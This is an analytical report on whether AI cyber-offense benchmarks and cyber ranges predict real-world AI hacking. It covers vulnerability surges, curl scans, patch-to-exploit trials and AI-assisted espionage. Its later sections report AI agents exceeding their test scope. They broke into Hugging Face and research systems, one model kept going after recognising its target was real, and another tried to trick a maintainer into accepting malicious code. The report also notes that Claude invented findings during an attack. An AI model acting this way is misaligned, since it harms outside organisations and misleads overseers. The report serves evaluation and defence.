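AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But an attacker can keep trying after a refusal, and OpenAI's tests did not measure whether someone could keep getting past the safeguards for the length of a 15-hour attack.

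The results still apply to anyone who steals the model or bypasses its protections. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a more permissive version of GPT-6.2, but still monitors how they use it.

The result also overstates the danger of a real attack because there was no security team. Zero Energy's automated controls could block an action, but nobody was watching for signs of an intruder, cutting off infected machines or changing stolen passwords. A median of 15.4 hours would give an attentive team a long time to react. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender with full control of every machine completely stopped an attacker in some networks but not all.

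Models show little sign of getting better at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. This suggests that adding defenders to Zero Energy would lower Astra's success rate. The size of the drop is uncertain because an agent that faces no defenders has no reason to avoid detection, and one that expected them might take fewer risks. Some real companies would not notice the agent anyway.

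The third problem was a set-up mistake that, according to Thesis9, let the models reach more of the company's internal systems from the start than AISI had planned. The models had no passwords or other login details, but AISI says they effectively began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company.

This mistake makes the test poor evidence that the models could break in from the internet, but it has much less effect on the claim that they could take over a well-secured network once inside. It does not make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones in this respect, because the earlier range gave agents access to the network on purpose. It also does not seem to explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the mistake. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network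 and another inside.

Other features of the test could have made it harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not download tools or look up documentation, as a real attacker's agent could. Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users and is smaller than most company networks. An attacker therefore has less to navigate, but also fewer ways in and no employees to trick into giving up a password. It is unclear which effect is larger.

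AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do in this kind of network, because with more tokens or a better scaffold they might have solved it faster or solved something harder. It would be misleading about the danger to a monitored company, where the same models with the same budget might do worse.

AISI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". AISI treats Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. Irregular found that the same model had no success against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had stronger defences than Zero Energy, which follows good practice but has nobody watching it. A company can therefore judge its risk better by comparing its own defences with those in each test, and many companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy did. The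 NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency helped with the range, so its warning is not independent confirmation of the result.

AISI's one piece of evidence from outside its ranges is a case study in which a model found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' work and data. The attack chained five independent steps. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compares the skills involved to those its ranges test. This single case shows that unplanned weaknesses of this kind exist outside a simulation and that a model can find one cheaply, but it cannot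 show how often models find them.

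## What AI systems have done to real software and networks

By late 2026 there was enough evidence from real software and networks to check some of the tests against it. The quality of that evidence depends partly on who reported it, since several items come from companies describing their own models, and partly on whether it allows a comparison, such as between several models attacking the same flaws.

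| Evidence | Who reported it | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | Software makers, with outside analysts counting them | Months before and after Mythos Preview appeared |
| AI scans of curl | The project's lead maintainer | Several tools on the same code, but one after another |
| Exploits for recent patches | The models' developer | Several models on the same flaws |
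| Espionage and crime | Mostly the developer of the model the attackers used | Almost none, because nobody knows how many attempts there were |
| Incidents during tests | The testers and one victim | Runs with and without an incident, in two of three cases |

### A surge in published flaws

Software makers list vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical. Epoch AI counted the high and critical entries from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May.

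The rise continued over the summer. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 1,550 entries for the same organisations in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the announcement. Across all organisations, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 7,995 high and critical entries in November, nearly five times the monthly average for 2025.

Forecasters underestimated the surge even after it had begun. A mid-year update from FIRST, an association of security teams, projected roughly 66,000 entries of all severities for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The running total of Epoch AI's monthly counts passed that figure in September and reached 106,000 by the end of November.

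Better models are only one possible cause of the rise. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for searching their software, and OpenAI started a similar programme, so people were also searching much harder. FIRST's forecasters attribute part of the rise to changes in reporting. The timing is also imprecise because the counts use publication dates instead of discovery dates. Across all organisations, there were more high and critical entries in March than in April. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview before the announcement, which may explain some of the March entries.

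The 21 organisations' figures rose faster than the overall total, which was about 57% above its 2025 average in April and 99% above it in May. Early access to strong models could explain the increase, but large organisations could also afford to search more. A fair test would give an older model and a newer one the same budget on the same code.

Anthropic's own count of its discoveries is harder to assess. Garrity (2026) compared it with the company's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 claimed findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger after almost five months. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

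Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are genuine, because the ledger contains more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. But another 2,096 were with maintainers and had no confirmed fix, so it is too early to tell from the ledger whether the claim is right. Anthropic says that human checking limits how quickly it can report flaws. The severity gap is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because it is a difference between two ratings of the same flaws. It should affect Epoch AI's counts less, because these use the rating from the organisation that issued the entry when that rating exists.

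The AI Cyber Challenge came closest of the earlier tests to predicting this pattern, since its systems also found real bugs, not all of which maintainers considered security problems. But it was too small to predict the size of the surge. ExploitGym and ExploitBench could not have predicted the size either, because they do not test discovery.

### Twelve more flaws in curl

Many people took the curl results as evidence that Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities was overrated. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead maintainer, gives the most direct account in *curl up 2026 summary* and a companion post. Someone with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg lists three false positives and one ordinary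 bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real.

Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, but he recognised that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each of two equally good tools finds any given bug 80% of the time. The first tool finds about 80, and the second then finds about 16 of the remaining 20.

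Epoch AI goes further and suggests that earlier models had found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but later events make this doubtful. Within weeks, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, and the Mythos Preview report accounted for at most one. Security researchers, many using AI, were sending in more than one report a day. The scan therefore missed flaws that other people found. One scan cannot show whether Mythos Preview would have found them with more attempts or better instructions.

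The last curl vulnerability rated high severity dates from October 2023, and every one found since has been low or medium. Stenberg reports that 41 of 45 findings from another AI scan identified real problems, but he called their severity trivial. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing research would have predicted that each new flaw in such a well-searched program would take more work to find, but not how many flaws were left.

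### From a recent patch to an exploit

In 2008, Brumley and colleagues warned that attackers might quickly turn patches into exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on the same problem, using flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had recently fixed:

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 18 | 21 |
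| Information supplied | The change to the source code, the affected component, a severity rating, and builds from before and after the fix | Compiled files from before and after the fix, an approximate reconstruction of the old code, a list of changes, and Microsoft's public notice |
| Flaws for which Mythos Preview produced a PoV | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first and last PoV | 12 minutes and about 3 hours | 31 minutes and under 6 hours |
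| Flaws that Mythos Preview exploited | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws that other models exploited | Opus 4.8 two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each | None |

A Firefox exploit had to read a secret from a file the engine should not have been able to reach, and it had to fail on the repaired version. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the system. The team reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine, and an AI judge checked that the exploit used the assigned flaw. This grading combines ExploitBench's automatic checks with ExploitGym's judge.

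Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its slowest in about twelve hours. Each time is the fastest success in three attempts at one flaw, so the times apply to an attacker who works on every flaw at once. The Windows PoVs cost about $2,200 in total and the exploits $15,700, or roughly $2,000 per successful exploit.

Xiao and colleagues compare this speed with the time users take to install updates. The Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. On Windows, a fast update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers and forces a restart on day 11. The trial used old patches in a laboratory, so it shows only what an attacker could have built in that time.

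An attack also takes more than an exploit. The team notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but that period includes everything the attackers did to prepare. In the trial, the Firefox exploits targeted only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine.

The results also cast some doubt on Microsoft's predictions of which flaws attackers will exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview fully exploited one of those rated unlikely. It also produced PoVs for 13 of the 14, but this is weaker evidence, because a flaw that can cause a crash may still be unlikely to be exploited.

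ExploitBench would have closely predicted the Firefox result. The two set-ups are similar, and Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the flaws in both (18 of 41 and 8 of 18). The match is partly luck, since the margin of error for 18 flaws is about 23 percentage points. But ExploitBench would also have correctly predicted that the public models would exploit few flaws or none.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* gives Mythos Preview a 72.4% success rate in an earlier test on the same Firefox engine. That figure appears to be based on attempts, while the 44% is based on separate flaws. The earlier test would have been a worse guide because a model can score well per attempt by exploiting a few easy flaws repeatedly.

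ExploitGym would have been a misleading guide to Mythos Preview's performance on Windows. The model exploited 38% of the Windows flaws but only 6% of ExploitGym's Linux kernel flaws, even with the mitigations off. The difference probably comes more from how the flaws were chosen than from the operating systems. The Windows flaws were all of a kind that lets a user gain extra privileges, while many of ExploitGym's may be impossible to exploit.

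As on KEX-bench, counting crashes would have hidden the main difference between the models. On Windows, Opus 4.8 produced PoVs for 15 flaws and Mythos Preview for 18, but only Mythos Preview produced any exploits. Opus 4.8 built several primitives but could not combine them.

### Attacks that people directed

Laboratory trials cannot show whether attackers use these abilities. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions.

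Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic bases the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how well the campaign would have gone without the human decisions.

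Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. A benchmark gives no credit for a false claim, but a real attacker has no automatic grader and must spend time checking, which benchmark success rates don't measure.

The group relied mainly on standard, freely available tools, so tests of advanced exploit writing would have predicted its success poorly. AISI's ranges were closer to the task, but they would have been informative only if scored by steps. No model completed The Last Ones until 2026, so every model available to the group would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail basis. A model that can do half of an attack may already be useful if people make the main decisions.

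Similar methods have since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 by suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

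These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of them Mythos-class. The versions of these models tested in ExploitBench's main set-up never ran their own code in V8. A low score on a hard exploit benchmark therefore does not mean a model is harmless. Anthropic considers AI's help across all stages of an attack a greater risk than its ability to write exploits.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research group IAPS, describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The case shows how much damage was possible, but there is no similar attack without AI to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the damage AI made possible.

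### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems or people during hacking tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so humans were much less involved than in the espionage campaign.

The most serious case came from OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

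The victim's account supports the main facts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part, reports that an autonomous AI system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models. The incident is better evidence than most of the record because attacker and victim examined it separately.

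The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI models had produced answers graded as correct for the other 700, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check which flaw an agent had used, so these results do not show that 78% of the assigned flaws are exploitable.

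After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Their instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

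The third disclosure, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), covers 122 runs of seven models in late July. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do this elsewhere. Some agents used material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution.

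Different tests would have predicted different parts of these incidents. Anthropic's cases needed only basic techniques, so simple capture-the-flag and web tests were enough to show that the models had the skill. The Hugging Face attack was harder and used several zero-days, but Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out one like it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would have suggested that they could not, although a stronger model led the Hugging Face intrusion.

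No score for hacking skill could have predicted that the agents would attack outsiders, because tests of that skill measure whether an agent can reach its target and usually not whether it leaves everyone else alone. The ranges also contain no real employees or maintainers, so they could not show whether an agent would try to deceive one.

### Who is missing from the record

Attackers seldom publish their methods or failures, and an AI company usually sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for hacking-related misuse. The people it caught may have been less careful than those it missed. Its published case studies are an even more selective sample, because it chose them for being notable or new.

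Uneven detection and selective publication can distort a success rate in either direction. Suppose attackers run 100 operations and 20 succeed. If investigators detect half of the failures but only a quarter of the successes, they see 40 failures and 5 successes, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. If they then publish all five successes but only five of the failures, readers see a rate of 50%.

Victims miss attacks too. Claude broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. A quiet espionage operation would be even harder to count.

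Selection also affects figures for the speed of attacks. IAPS cites a tracker in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. Attackers have probably become faster, but such an average includes only flaws that somebody has already exploited, so it leaves out recent flaws that will take years to exploit. If attackers always exploited half of all flaws within a day and the other half after two years, someone who looked at the newest flaws after a month would see only the first half and calculate an average of less than a day, even though attackers had not become faster. The survival analysis that Hazimeh and colleagues used for fuzzers would avoid this error.

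Defenders also affect the record of attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. If they succeed, no attack will use the flaws it found. The lack of a catastrophe after the release of GPT-5.5, which some sceptics pointed out, could mean that the benchmarks exaggerated the danger, that safeguards and patches worked, or that attackers had not yet been caught.

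IAPS recommends a US bureau of cyber statistics to collect data on incidents independently of AI developers. The bureau would miss attacks that nobody notices, but consistent reporting could show whether break-ins rise after stronger models become available. It would also need to record which systems had installed the relevant patches, to separate the models' effect from that of better defences.
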